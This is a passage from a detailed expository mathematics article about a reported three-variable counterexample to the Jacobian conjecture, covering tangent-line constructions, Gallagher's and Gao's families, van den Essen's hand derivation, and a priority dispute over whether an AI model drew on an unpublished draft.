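| (x, u, γ) to (x, γ, w) | −γ |
| (x, γ, w) to (c, X, Y) | γ · 2γ |
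| (c, X, Y) to (c, X/c, Y/c²) | 1/c³ = 1/(γ³x³) |

In the third row, the sweep contributes 2γ and c = γx contributes the other γ. Everything cancels except the 2. The order used for F swaps the first and last outputs, which changes the determinant to −2.

The division also moves the fold of the sweep to infinity. Over a target with c ≠ 0, a tangent line with γ ≠ 0 gives exactly one preimage,

x = c/γ, y = (w − γ)/c, z = (2 − κxy − γ)/x².

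When two tangent lines merge, γ tends to zero on both, so x = c/γ goes to infinity, as it did for F.

### Keeping the result polynomial

The calculation so far works for any p, but the map is usually not polynomial, because its formula divides by powers of γ and x. For a counterexample, both divisions must be exact.

The sweep gives X = p(γu) + 2γ, which is divisible by γ if and only if p(0) = 0. Since q′ = wp′/2 and q(0) = 0, the polynomial q(w) is divisible by w², so Y = q(γu) + γ²u is always divisible by γ².

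That leaves the powers of x. At x = 0 we have u = 1 and γ = 2, hence w = 2. For X/γ to be divisible by x it must vanish there, which means p(2) = −4. For Y/γ² to be divisible by x², it must also vanish at x = 0, which means q(2) = −4, and in addition its term in xy must vanish. Working out that term gives

κ(p′(2) + 4) = 2p′(2) + 4.

This fixes κ unless p′(2) = −4, when there is no solution. Integrating q′ = wp′/2 by parts turns the condition on q(2) into a condition on the integral of p. The full list is then

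- p(0) = 0,
- p(2) = −4,
- the integral of p from 0 to 2 is zero,
- p′(2) ≠ −4.

These are the conditions in Gallagher's general recipe, as Gao reports it, up to a change of units. Gallagher works on the interval from 0 to 1 and requires p(1) = −1.

No parabola satisfies these conditions. If p has degree 1, then p(0) = 0 and p(2) = −4 force p = −2w, whose integral from 0 to 2 is −4 rather than the required value. This agrees with the Galois theorem, which excludes the Keller map of geometric degree 2 that a parabola would give.

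In degree 2, write p = ew² + fw. The conditions at 2 and on the integral are

4e + 2f = −4 and 8e/3 + 2f = 0.

Their only solution is e = −3, f = 4, so

p = −3w² + 4w and q = −w³ + w².

Here p′(2) = −8, which gives κ = 3. The map is F.

### The cuspidal cubic behind F

For this p and q, X and Y are the products bc and ac² from Shaska's calculation of the determinant. The equation W = 0 becomes, after doubling,

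w³ − 2w² + Xw − 2Y = 0,

which is Gao's cubic for w = cs. The root s of φ that marks a preimage therefore also marks a tangent line, with slope cs/2.

For the target (−1, −1, 1), whose preimages the cubic φ gave earlier, X and Y are both −1. The three tangent lines through (−1, −1) are:

| w | Point of contact | Slope | γ | x = c/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1/2 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | (−7, 2) | −1/2 | 3 | 1/3 |
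| 2 | (−4, −4) | 1 | 3/2 | 2/3 |

The last column agrees with the x-coordinates found from φ.

The curve has one singular point. At w = 2/3 both p′ = 4 − 6w and q′ = w(2 − 3w) are zero, so the moving point stops and turns back, making a cusp at

(p, q) = (4/3, 4/27).

Through an ordinary point of the curve pass its own tangent line, which counts twice, and one other. The double one has γ = 0 and gives no preimage, so one preimage remains. At the cusp the second derivative W″ = −p′/2 vanishes too, and all three tangent lines coincide. None of them has γ ≠ 0, so F sends no point to a target with

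bc = 4/3 and ac² = 4/27.

These equations describe the curve of omitted targets found earlier, so the whole curve in ℂ³ comes from a single point in the plane.

A formula of Plücker confirms the number of tangent lines. If the only singularities of a plane curve of degree D are δ ordinary nodes (points where the curve crosses itself) and k ordinary cusps, then the curve has D(D − 1) − 2δ − 3k tangent lines through a general point. For a cubic with one cusp, this is 6 − 3 = 3.

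Targets with c = 0 again need separate treatment, because X and Y are both zero there.

### Gallagher's family

A polynomial p of degree m with p(0) = 0 has m coefficients. The two linear equations, for p(2) and for the integral, leave m − 2 of them free, subject to p′(2) ≠ −4. The resulting Keller map has geometric degree m + 1.

One choice that works for every m ≥ 3 is

p = −3w² + 4w + the derivative of wᵐ⁻¹(w − 2)².

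The extra derivative vanishes at 0 and at 2, and its integral from 0 to 2 is zero because wᵐ⁻¹(w − 2)² vanishes at both ends. So p still satisfies the first three conditions. It also has p′(2) = 2ᵐ − 8, which equals −4 only when m = 2. Together with F, this gives a counterexample in three variables for every geometric degree from three up, which is Gallagher's theorem.

For p of degree m, the components have polynomial degrees 5m − 3, 5m − 4 and 4, so each additional preimage raises the first two degrees by 5. All these maps share F's scaling symmetry because they are also built from xy and x²z, but for m > 2 they contain higher powers of z.

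Composing Keller maps gives another Keller map and multiplies their geometric degrees, so composing F with itself repeatedly gives degrees 9, 27 and all higher powers of 3. The family adds every whole number between the powers of 3. Since the Galois theorem rules out 2, the possible geometric degrees of a Keller map in three variables are exactly 1, for the automorphisms, and every whole number from 3 up.

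A different family does the same thing without any reference to tangent lines. Migus (2026), in *Generic degrees of real polynomial Keller maps with non-dense image*, takes it from an anonymous manuscript of July 20. Let B be the long bracket u²z + y²(4 + 3xy) in Alpöge's formula. Leave a alone, add u²xᵈ⁻²Bᵈ to b, and subtract ((d − 2)/d)xᵈBᵈ from c. The determinant is still −2. In terms of the ratio v = x/u, which is 1/s, the equation for the preimages under F is

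2av³ − bv² + 2v − c = 0.

The change adds one term, (2/d)aᵈvᵈ, to the left side, so for d ≥ 4 the equation has degree d and the map has geometric degree d. The polynomials are much larger than Gallagher's. For geometric degree 4, they have degrees 7, 26 and 24, while those in Gallagher's online note have degrees 12, 11 and 4.

### Gao's map of geometric degree four

If p has degree 3, the conditions leave one free number, which we call α:

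p = −3w² + 4w + αw(w − 1)(w − 2).

The value α = 0 gives F, and α = 2 is excluded because then p′(2) = −4. Gao solved the divisibility conditions directly and worked out the case α = 1 in full. Here

p = w³ − 6w² + 6w,

q = (3/8)w⁴ − 2w³ + (3/2)w²,

and p′(2) = −6, so κ = 4 and γ = 2 − 4xy − x²z.

Gao's map G lists its outputs in the opposite order to F. They are

g₁ = γx,

g₂ = (γ²u³ − 6γu² + 6u + 2)/x,

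g₃ = ((3/8)γ²u⁴ − 2γu³ + (3/2)u² + u)/x².

At x = 0 the numerators are 4 − 12 + 6 + 2 = 0 and 3/2 − 4 + 3/2 + 1 = 0, as they must be. When multiplied out, G has 33 terms, about twice as many as F, and its components have degrees 4, 11 and 12. Its Jacobian determinant is 2.

For a target with g₁ ≠ 0, put X = g₁g₂ and Y = g₁²g₃. The tangent lines through (X, Y) correspond to the roots of

(1/4)w⁴ − 2w³ + 3w² − Xw + 2Y.

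The target (1, −80/27, 0) has four preimages. They correspond to the roots −2/3, 0, 10/3 and 16/3, where γ is 2, −40/27, 10/3 and −8, and their x-coordinates are 1/2, −27/40, 3/10 and −1/8, respectively. The third preimage is (3/10, 0, −400/27). At this point y = 0, so u = 1 and γ = 2 + 4/3 = 10/3, which gives g₁ = 1.

The curve for G is a quartic with two cusps, at w = 2 ± √2, and one node, at (−4, 1/2). Plücker's formula gives 12 − 2 − 6 = 4 tangent lines through a general point. At the node, the tangent lines of the two branches each count twice, which accounts for all four. Both have γ = 0, so a target over the node has no preimage. At a cusp, the cuspidal tangent counts three times, which leaves one other line.

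| Position of (X, Y), with g₁ ≠ 0 | Tangent lines | Example target | Preimages |
|---|---|---|---|
| off the curve | four single | (1, −80/27, 0) | 4 |
| ordinary point of the curve | one double, two single | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| either cusp | one triple, one single | (1, −4 − 4√2, −11/2 − 4√2) | 1 |
| the node | two double | (1, −4, 1/2) | 0 |

So G omits the curve (g, −4/g, 1/(2g²)) with g ≠ 0. F omits a similar curve, but because of a cusp.

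Fibres of three points occur on the plane g₁ = 0. As with F, one preimage comes from the plane x = 0, and the surface γ = 0 supplies two more unless g₂² = 24g₃, when it supplies none. For example,

(0, 0, −1/3), (1, −4/3, 22/3) and (−1, 4/3, 22/3)

all go to (0, 0, −1/6), much like the three points in Alpöge's post. G therefore has fibres of every size from 0 to 4.

On this plane G always has fewer than its usual four preimages, whereas F usually has all three on the plane c = 0. The missing one can be followed explicitly. The target (g, 0, 0), with g ≠ 0, has the two preimages

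(g/2, 0, 0) and (−g/18, 24/g, 8208/g²).

As g tends to zero, the first preimage tends to the origin and the second goes to infinity, although its x-coordinate tends to zero. At X = Y = 0 the quartic has a double root at 0, a root at 2 and a root at 6, and the preimage that goes to infinity corresponds to the root at 6. The cubic for F has only the double root at 0 and the root at 2.

A real map of odd geometric degree has at least one real preimage over every typical real target, because the non-real preimages come in conjugate pairs. G has even degree, and some real targets have no real preimage under it. Over (1, 0, 10), for example, the quartic is positive at every real w, so all four preimages are non-real, and the same is true of all nearby real targets. Migus proves that real Keller maps of a given geometric degree in three or more variables can miss an open region of real targets exactly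 when that degree is even and at least 4.

### Whether F is an isolated accident

The family explains most of the cancellations that looked to Tao like a miracle. The tangent-line construction makes the determinant constant for every p. The only remaining condition is that the divisions be exact, which for a quadratic p amounts to two linear equations in two unknowns. F is the unique solution in the lowest possible degree, and from degree 3 on the solutions have free parameters. The construction itself is unexpected because one extra variable is enough to cancel the γ from the sweep and still leave polynomials.

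Gallagher's maps of different geometric degrees cannot be turned into one another by applying polynomial automorphisms before or after them, because such changes of coordinates preserve the number of preimages. Applying these automorphisms to F would easily produce infinitely many variants, but they would hardly count as new counterexamples.

Maps of the same geometric degree are harder to compare. In the units used here, Gallagher's own degree-four example starts from p = 2w − w³, which is the case α = −1, while G is the case α = 1. Gao shows that both belong to the same general family but does not determine whether polynomial changes of coordinates turn one into the other.

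## How the map was found and how it can be derived by hand

Factoring cubics and sweeping out tangent lines both produce F from scratch, but these explanations appeared after Alpöge's post. Little is still known about how Claude Fable 5 reached the formula. A derivation that van den Essen published in September 2026 shows that it could have been found by hand.

### What Alpöge and Anthropic have disclosed

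Alpöge thanked Mathew and the model in his post but did not say how the work was divided. Ramos and colleagues wrote cautiously that Alpöge credited the model with "work leading to the map". According to 李's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*, Alpöge added in replies under the post that the related Dixmier and Poisson conjectures were also affected. He had announced the Jacobian result first because it was better known.

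Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, less than six weeks earlier. Neither the company nor Alpöge appears to have published a fuller account since. They have not disclosed the prompt, the transcript or the number of failed attempts. They also have not said whether the model used a computer algebra system or the web, or whether Alpöge asked it for a proof, a counterexample or whichever it could find.

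This affects what the result shows about the model, but not whether F is a counterexample. Before the counterexample appeared, Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, had described two rival accounts of scientific results from language models, one in which the model reasons its way to new knowledge and one in which it repeats other people's work without attribution. Mossel argued that outsiders struggle to tell which is true because they can see neither the training data nor the transcript, and both are missing in this case.

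Aaron Lou later gave the problem to an internal version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without web search. Codex found essentially the same map and wrote out its strategy. This is some evidence that the discovery did not depend on one model or one lucky run.

But Lou ran Codex after the answer was public. Anyone setting up such a run knew that the conjecture was false and that three variables were enough, so they knew a long search for a counterexample could succeed. Turning off web search stops a model from looking up the map, but the model may have seen it in training, and outsiders cannot inspect an internal model's training data. We also can't infer Fable's strategy from Codex's, because very different methods lead to the same formula.

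### Starting from a component that factors

Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. A former student, Jan Schoone, emailed him the counterexample on July 20. Another former student, Stefan Maubach, told him by phone that its third component, c = xγ, was a "fake coordinate", meaning a component of a Keller map that cannot be a component of an automorphism. It cannot be one because it factors, and components of automorphisms never do.

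The remark suggests choosing a polynomial that factors, then looking for two more polynomials that make the Jacobian determinant a nonzero constant. If they exist, the map formed by the three polynomials is a counterexample.

Not every factoring polynomial is a candidate. Its partial derivatives form a row of the Jacobian matrix, so they must never all be zero at the same point. In two variables the simplest example is

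x + x²y = x(1 + xy).

The partial derivatives of x + x²y are 1 + 2xy and x². The second is zero only when x = 0, where the first equals 1. But the polynomial has no suitable partner in two variables. Arne Magnus proved in 1955 that a two-variable Keller map is an automorphism if either component has prime degree, and this polynomial has degree 3.

Van den Essen therefore added a third variable. Adding xz doesn't work, because the partial derivatives of x + x²y + xz all vanish where x = 0 and z = −1. Adding x²z only replaces y by y + z, so it gives nothing new. He chose x + x²y + x³z, which he considered the simplest natural generalization.

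For the other two components he again took what seemed simplest, polynomials linear in z. The map to be found is then

E = (P + Rz, Q + Sz, x + x²y + x³z),

where P, Q, R and S are polynomials in x and y. He also assumed that R and S are not constant multiples of each other. Otherwise, subtracting a multiple of one component from the other would leave a component without z, which he thought unlikely in a counterexample.

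The determinant of E is quadratic in z. Its z² and z coefficients must vanish, and the remaining part must be a nonzero constant.

### The z² coefficient

With subscripts for partial derivatives, the z² coefficient vanishes when

(xRₓ − 3R)S_y = (xSₓ − 3S)R_y.

Van den Essen did not try to find every solution. He looked for one of degree at most 1 in x, with

R = r₀ + r₁x and S = s₀ + s₁x,

where the four coefficients are polynomials in y. Comparing powers of x gives three equations. Two of them make s₀ a constant multiple of r₀ and r₁ a constant multiple of s₁. Subtracting multiples of one component of E from the other removes s₀ and r₁, without affecting whether the determinant is constant. The third equation becomes

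2r₀′s₁ = 3r₀s₁′,

which means that r₀²/s₁³ has derivative zero. So the square of r₀ is a constant times the cube of s₁. This is possible only if, up to constants, r₀ is the cube of some polynomial w and s₁ is its square. Hence

R = w³ and S = xw².

Substituting these back shows that they solve the equation even when w depends on x as well as y. In F, the coefficients of z in a and b are u³ and 3xu², which have this form.

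### The z coefficient

Apart from multiples of x², the z coefficient of the determinant is now xw⁴w_y. For it to vanish, x must divide w⁴w_y. Van den Essen chose a w that x does not divide, so x has to divide w_y. This makes w a nonzero constant plus a multiple of x, and rescaling the components turns the constant into 1. The simplest such polynomial that involves y is

v = 1 + λxy,

where λ is a nonzero number still to be found. (Van den Essen calls this polynomial u, but it equals the u of F only when λ = 1.)

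With w = v, dividing the z coefficient by x²v leaves the condition

2x(λx²Pₓ + P_y) − 3v(λx²Qₓ + Q_y) = −2v⁴ + (1 − λ)v³.

The right side depends on x and y only through v. The left side does too if

P = y²p(v) and Q = yq(v)

for polynomials p and q in one variable. Van den Essen chose this form because it was the simplest possible solution. It also builds in the scaling symmetry of F, although he does not mention that.

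The condition then becomes an equation in v alone:

(2/λ)(v − 1)[v(v − 1)p′ + 2p] − 3v[v(v − 1)q′ + q] = −2v⁴ + (1 − λ)v³.

Setting v = 0 gives p(0) = 0. Since the right side has degree 4, van den Essen took p and q of degree at most 2:

p = p₂v² + p₁v and q = q₂v² + q₁v + q₀.

Comparing coefficients determines q:

q₂ = 1/3 + 2p₂/(3λ),

q₁ = λ/3 + 2(p₁ − p₂)/(3λ),

q₀ = −2p₁/(3λ).

Only p₁, p₂ and λ remain unknown.

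### The constant part

The part of the determinant without z is a polynomial in v of degree at most 6, and every term except the constant one must vanish.

The coefficient of v⁶ is a multiple of (p₂ − λ)². So p₂ = λ, and the formula for q₂ gives q₂ = 1.

The coefficient of v is then a multiple of p₁(4p₁ − 2λ − λ²). If p₁ were zero, the constant term would be zero as well, so

p₁ = (2λ + λ²)/4.

This makes the constant term (λ + 2)²/(24λ). A constant polynomial has the same value everywhere, so this number must equal the value at v = 1, which is −(λ + 1)/3. Setting them equal gives

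(λ + 2)² = −8λ(λ + 1),

or 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. The left side is (3λ + 2)², so the only solution is λ = −2/3. The other unknowns follow:

v = 1 − (2/3)xy,

p = −(2/3)v² − (2/9)v,

q = v² − (2/3)v − 2/9.

So far, these values satisfy only some of the conditions, since the coefficients of v², v³, v⁴ and v⁵ have not entered individually. Van den Essen leaves the final check to the reader. It is short if one keeps p₁ and λ as letters and sets only p₂ = λ. The part without z is then

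[2p₁² − p₁σv + ρσv³ − 2ρ²v⁴]/(3λ³),

where

ρ = p₁ − λ − λ² and σ = 4p₁ − 2λ − λ².

The v⁵ and v² terms cancel for any p₁ and λ. Since p₁ cannot be zero, the other terms vanish exactly when ρ = σ = 0. Since λ is also nonzero, the only solution to these two equations is λ = −2/3, p₁ = −2/9. The determinant is then 2p₁²/(3λ³) = −1/9.

The result is the Keller map

E = (v³z + y²p(v), xv²z + yq(v), x + x²y + x³z).

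Its third component factors as x(1 + xy + x²z), so E is a counterexample.

### The same map in different units

E is F with its coordinates rescaled. To get E from F, first replace

(x, y, z) by (x/2, −4y/3, −8z),

then apply F, and finally multiply the first output by −1/8 and the second by −1/12. The first step turns u = 1 + xy into 1 − (2/3)xy, which is v, and c into

x + x²y + x³z.

The determinants agree too. The change of inputs has determinant 16/3 and the change of outputs 1/96, so the determinant of E is

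(1/96) · (−2) · (16/3) = −1/9.

Alpöge's three points become (0, 0, 1/32), (2, 9/8, −13/16) and (−2, −9/8, −13/16), and E sends all three to (1/32, 0, 0).

Van den Essen noticed one more thing afterwards. Replacing y by y − xz in E turns its third component into

x + x²(y − xz) + x³z = x + x²y.

This substitution is an automorphism, so the new map is still a counterexample. The two-variable polynomial that Magnus's theorem rules out in the plane therefore works in three dimensions, which van den Essen had assumed was too much to hope for.

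### How much the answer guided the choices

The derivation uses nothing beyond partial derivatives and comparing coefficients. But it depends on several guesses, and each one discards a large number of other maps:

| Choice | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Third component x + x²y + x³z | Every other starting polynomial that factors |
| Other two components linear in z | Maps with higher powers of z, including Gallagher's for geometric degree 4 and up |
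| R = w³ and S = xw² | Any other solutions of the z² equation |
| x does not divide w | Solutions in which it does |
| w = 1 + λxy | Every other w that equals 1 at x = 0 |
| P = y²p(v) and Q = yq(v) | Maps without the scaling symmetry |
| p and q of degree at most 2 | Solutions of higher degree |

The choice of starting polynomial relies most on hindsight, as van den Essen acknowledges. He chose it while looking at Alpöge's map, and it differs from the map's third component only in its coefficients.

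He justifies the later choices by simplicity, and most of them would look reasonable to someone who had never seen F. But F satisfies every one of them. Someone making the same guesses in 2025 would have had no sign that they were on the right track. If one guess had been slightly too restrictive, the equations would have had no solution, and the person guessing could not have distinguished this from the failures expected if the conjecture were true.

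The last stage doesn't raise this doubt, because once the form of the map is fixed, the equations determine λ, p₁ and p₂ without further use of Alpöge's formula. The coefficients that make F look so arbitrary are therefore easy to find, and the hard part is choosing a form for which the equations have a solution.

So a person could have found the map by hand, in a few pages, at any time since 1939, but the discovery still wasn't easy. Van den Essen had studied the problem for four decades and, by his own account, first tried this route after receiving a counterexample by email. Knowing that one existed, with a component as simple as xγ, made the calculation worth trying.

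### The Borisov–Gabber–Vasiu draft

There is also a dispute about whether AI systems drew on unpublished human work. It concerns a long manuscript by Borisov, Gabber and Vasiu, *On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem*, dated January 14, 2025. The three completed a new version in September 2026 that includes a statement by Vasiu about AI. On September 11, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quoted the statement.

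Vasiu wrote that the 2025 draft was posted on Ofer Gabber's web page on January 16 of that year without his knowledge. As he understood it, the draft "became a feed of the AI models" 18 months later. He pointed to two AI-written texts. The first was a seven-page paper about the counterexample that appeared on the website ulam.ai on July 20 and, he said, borrowed notation and concepts from the draft. The second was a 37-page file that a graduate student sent him on July 23. An AI system had produced it when asked how the seven-page paper related to the draft.

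The counterexample came from neither text. According to the reference list of *The generalized Dixmier conjecture and the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture* (2026), the ulam.ai paper is a research note verifying the map that Alpöge had already announced. If the paper does reuse the draft's notation, the system that wrote it had probably read the draft, but that is not evidence about Fable's run. The 37-page file is even weaker evidence, because the person who requested it had asked for a comparison with the draft. The file did lead Vasiu to correct a misprint in one of the theorems.

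The dates don't settle the matter either. Eighteen months after January 2025 is July 2026, which fits the two texts but is too late for the training of a model released on June 9. But the draft had been online for almost 17 months by June 9, so Anthropic could have included it in the training data. Fable could also have read it during the run if it had web access. There is no public evidence that either happened.

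The draft makes it unlikely that the model simply copied a counterexample. Its introduction lists as an open question whether every complex Keller map reaches every point of the target. F misses a curve, so the answer is no. The three mathematicians who wrote the draft would not have called the question open if they had known of such a map.

Most of the draft concerns characteristic p, meaning number systems in which p ones add up to zero, for some prime p. There the derivative of xᵖ is pxᵖ⁻¹ = 0, so x + xᵖ has derivative 1 everywhere even though it is not injective. Many of the draft's examples use this effect, which has no counterpart over the complex numbers. Kossivi Adjamagbo adapted the Jacobian conjecture to characteristic p by excluding maps whose geometric degree is a multiple of p. In 2025 Borisov and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove this version. On September 4, Vasiu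 (2026) and the same two colleagues posted the new version of the draft, which contains counterexamples to Adjamagbo's conjecture in every dimension from two up, but only the earlier draft counts for the question of priority.

It is harder to rule out that the method came from the 2025 draft. The draft constructs some of its maps using auxiliary spaces that contain ordinary affine space as a large open part, and its introduction raises the possibility that such methods could settle the complex surjectivity question. Tao also derives F through an auxiliary space, which turns out to be ℂ³ itself. The resemblance is only general, and mathematicians often build maps this way, but a model trained on the draft could have learned the strategy from it.

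On September 9 Alpöge replied on X that, to the extent that the path from the draft to the counterexample was plausible, the three mathematicians and their method deserved credit too. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether Fable drew on the draft. In the Leiden Declaration, published earlier in 2026, 16 mathematicians asked researchers to disclose their use of AI and to credit earlier work properly, as Smithsonian Magazine reported. Alpöge disclosed his use of AI in the post itself. Crediting earlier work is harder when the person using a model can't tell what it has drawn on. The transcript would show whether Fable opened the draft during the run, but not whether it had learned from the draft in training.

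## Counterexamples in every higher dimension, and none yet in two

A counterexample in three variables immediately gives one in every larger number of variables. But an older theorem about the plane rules out the obvious way of using F to get a counterexample in two variables.

### Adjoining identity coordinates

For n ≥ 4, let F × id be the map of ℂⁿ that applies F to the first three variables and leaves the others alone:

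(x, y, z, t₄, …, tₙ) ↦ (F(x, y, z), t₄, …, tₙ).

This is called adjoining identity coordinates, or stabilization. The first three outputs depend only on x, y and z, and the remaining outputs are the new variables themselves, so the Jacobian matrix has block rows (JF, 0) and (0, I), where I is the identity matrix of size n − 3. Its determinant is det JF · det I = −2 · 1 = −2.

For n = 4 the map is (x, y, z, t) ↦ (a, b, c, t). At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2, 0) its Jacobian matrix has rows

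(−9/16, −3/8, −1/8, 0), (3/8, 25/4, 3/4, 0), (−17/2, −3, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1).

Expanding along the last row leaves the three-by-three determinant from before, which is −2. Alpöge's three points, with a zero added to each, still collide:

(0, 0, −1/4, 0), (1, −3/2, 13/2, 0) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2, 0) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0, 0).

Any other number would work in place of the zero, as long as it is the same in all three points. Pissolato writes out the map for general n, and *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* correctly calls the extension trivial.

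A preimage of (a, b, c, t₄, …, tₙ) consists of a preimage of (a, b, c) under F followed by t₄, …, tₙ. So the geometric degree stays three, and each fibre again has three points, one point or none. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* adds that loops in the target permute the three preimages exactly as they do for F.

The map F × F sends (p, q) to (F(p), F(q)) for p and q in ℂ³, so it is a map from ℂ⁶ to itself. Its Jacobian matrix has two diagonal blocks, each with determinant −2, so its determinant is 4. A typical point in ℂ⁶ has 3 · 3 = 9 preimages, because any preimage of its first half can be paired with any preimage of its second. Alpöge's three points form nine ordered pairs with the same image. With k copies of F, the determinant is (−2)ᵏ and the geometric degree is 3ᵏ.

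*A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) notes that the three points are rational, so the conjecture in three variables fails over every field of characteristic zero. Adding coordinates extends the counterexample to every higher dimension.

### When two maps count as the same

All these examples are F with extra variables added. To ask whether higher dimensions contain other counterexamples, we need a rule for when two maps count as the same.

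Gao calls two polynomial maps H and K of ℂⁿ equivalent if

H = α ∘ K ∘ β

for some polynomial automorphisms α and β. So β changes the source coordinates and α the target coordinates, independently of each other. Van den Essen's map E is equivalent to F in this sense, with α and β that only rescale. The Jacobian determinant can change under equivalence, since doubling one output doubles it, but the geometric degree cannot.

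Adjoining identity coordinates also preserves the geometric degree. Gallagher's three-variable maps have every geometric degree from three up, so padding them this way gives every such degree in every higher dimension. Geometric degree therefore can't distinguish a new higher-dimensional counterexample from a padded one. The useful question is whether some Keller map in four or more variables is not equivalent to any map of the form Φ × id, with Φ in fewer variables.

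F is not equivalent to a plane map with a coordinate added, because the sets that the two kinds of map miss have different shapes. F misses a curve with one point for each nonzero c, which has the shape of the complex line with one point removed. Suppose F were equivalent to Φ × id for some map Φ of the plane. Φ × id misses one whole line for each point of the plane that Φ misses. Since F misses only a curve, Φ would miss finitely many points, and the missed curve would be one or more complete complex lines after a change of coordinates. But every loop in a complete line can shrink to a point within that line, while a loop around the puncture in the curve that F misses can't shrink to a point within the curve.

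### Gao's maps in four and five variables

Gao extends the tangent-line construction from plane curves to surfaces and threefolds and works out four examples, F₄ to F₇. (The subscripts only number the maps. F₅, for instance, has four variables.)

| Map | Variables | Geometric degree | Determinant | Degrees of the components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₄ | 4 | 5 | −44/9 | 4, 11, 12, 21 |
| F₅ | 4 | 10 | 160/29 | 3, 12, 14, 16 |
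| F₆ | 5 | 6 | −290 | 7, 38, 40, 42, 44 |
| F₇ | 5 | 12 | 119377 | 7, 86, 89, 92, 95 |

A summary table in Gao's paper mistakenly gives −160/9 for F₅. The linear terms of F₅'s four components are x, y, −z and −160t/29, and their coefficients multiply to 160/29.

The maps are much larger than F. The longest component of F₆ has 904 terms, and four of the five components of F₇ each have between 14,000 and 26,000 terms.

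Gao proves that F₄, F₅ and F₇ are not equivalent to any map in fewer variables with identity coordinates adjoined, even after adjoining further identity coordinates to both sides. For example, Gallagher's family contains a map of geometric degree five, but padding it to four variables does not give a map equivalent to F₄.

For F₄ the proof uses missed targets again. Write c for the first output of F₄. When c ≠ 0, the preimages correspond to the simple roots of a quintic, which has the form

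s⁵ + s⁴ + As³ + Bs² + Ds + (B + 6),

where A, B and D depend on the target and can take any values. The map misses the target if this quintic has no simple root. Then its roots are either a single root repeated five times or a triple root and a double root.

A fivefold root would have to be −1/5 to match the coefficient of s⁴. The constant term would then be 1/3125 and B would be 2/25, which do not differ by 6. With a triple root ρ and a double root σ, the coefficient of s⁴ forces σ = −(1 + 3ρ)/2, and the constant term then requires

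3ρ⁵ + 2ρ⁴ + 2ρ³ − 2ρ² − ρ + 8 = 0.

This equation has five different solutions, and each gives one missed curve with a point for every nonzero c. Every target with c = 0 has a preimage. So F₄ misses five separate curves, each a punctured line, and the argument used for F shows that F₄ is not a padded three-variable map.

F₅ and F₇ need a finer version of the argument. Gao restores the preimages that have gone to infinity, so that every target of F₅ with c ≠ 0 has ten preimages counted with multiplicity. All ten coincide at exactly one target for each such c, and these targets form a punctured line. For F₇, he looks for an isolated point where five of the twelve preimages coincide. He finds one modulo 7, then uses Hensel's lemma, a standard way of lifting solutions modulo a prime, to show that an exact complex solution exists.

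F₆ turned out differently. It misses a surface that is the product of a punctured line and a complete line. The puncture shows that F₆ does not come from three variables, but the complete line leaves room for one identity coordinate. Gao found explicit automorphisms that split it off:

F₆ is equivalent to Ψ × id,

where Ψ is a four-variable map with determinant −54 and geometric degree six. Ψ misses a single punctured line, so it can't be reduced any further.

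At least three four-dimensional counterexamples, F₄, F₅ and Ψ, don't come from three-dimensional ones. Their geometric degrees are 5, 10 and 6, so no two of them are equivalent. The proofs are needed because a redundant variable can be hard to see. One of F₆'s five variables is redundant, but its construction uses all five, one of them quadratically, and the redundancy isn't apparent from its formula.

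In six or more variables, Gao's method can use an existing counterexample as an ingredient. The first stage of the six-variable construction works with F as the ingredient, but he has not shown that the resulting map can be made polynomial.

### Going down a dimension

Adjoining coordinates can sometimes be reversed. Suppose that one component of a Keller map of ℂⁿ is a coordinate, meaning that some polynomial automorphism of the source turns it into a single variable w. After that change, the map has w both as an input and as an output. For n = 3 it looks like

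(x, y, w) ↦ (f(x, y, w), g(x, y, w), w).

The last row of the Jacobian matrix is (0, 0, 1), so the determinant equals that of f and g with respect to x and y, and it is still a nonzero constant. Fixing w at any value therefore gives a Keller map of the plane. All preimages of a target have the same w as the target, so for typical w they are all preimages under the plane map too, and its geometric degree is the same.

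This works in higher dimensions for a family of maps by Harish, which Fonollosa (2026), in *Coordinate descents, monodromy, and finite normalization of marked-root maps*, analysed. There is one map for each n ≥ 3. Its targets are the polynomials P(T) of degree at most n in which T has coefficient 1, and the other n coefficients are the outputs. A typical preimage of P is a root r of P together with a number k satisfying

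kⁿ⁻² = P′(r).

A typical P has n roots, and each allows n − 2 choices of k, so the geometric degree is n(n − 2). When n = 3, the equation determines k and the root alone gives the preimage. The map is then F with b multiplied by −1/2 and c by 1/2. When n = 4, the geometric degree is eight.

For n ≥ 4, Fonollosa proves that n − 3 of the outputs can be simultaneously turned into variables. Fixing their values leaves a three-variable Keller map, still of geometric degree n(n − 2). For n = 4, the resulting three-variable maps have geometric degree eight.

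They are not equivalent to Gallagher's map, which is also in three variables and has the same geometric degree. The eight preimages of a typical target point form four pairs, since each root of P allows both k and −k. When the target moves around a loop, k and −k stay paired, so loops can produce at most 2⁴ · 4! = 384 permutations of the preimages. A relation between the derivatives at the roots and the discriminant halves this bound to 192. For Gallagher's map, loops produce all 8! = 40,320 permutations.

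### Why F does not give a plane counterexample

Fonollosa's descent stops at three variables. It could go from F to the plane only if one of F's outputs were a coordinate, and none is. The components a and c are ruled out because they factor, and a coordinate is always irreducible.

A different argument shows that the component b is not a coordinate. If it were, the surface b = 0 would be a copy of ℂ². The polynomial u = 1 + xy is never zero on this surface, because wherever u = 0, b equals 2/x, which is not zero. A polynomial with no zeros on ℂ² must be constant, but u is not constant on the surface, so the surface is not a copy of ℂ².

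On the level surface c = 1, γ = 1/x is never zero, and γ and w = γu serve as coordinates. The surface is the (γ, w)-plane without the line γ = 0, and on it F is the tangent sweep of the cuspidal cubic with its two outputs swapped. The sweep's Jacobian determinant is 2γ, which vanishes exactly on the missing line, so F is locally invertible on the surface. But the surface is not a plane without that line, and adding the line would make the map fold there.

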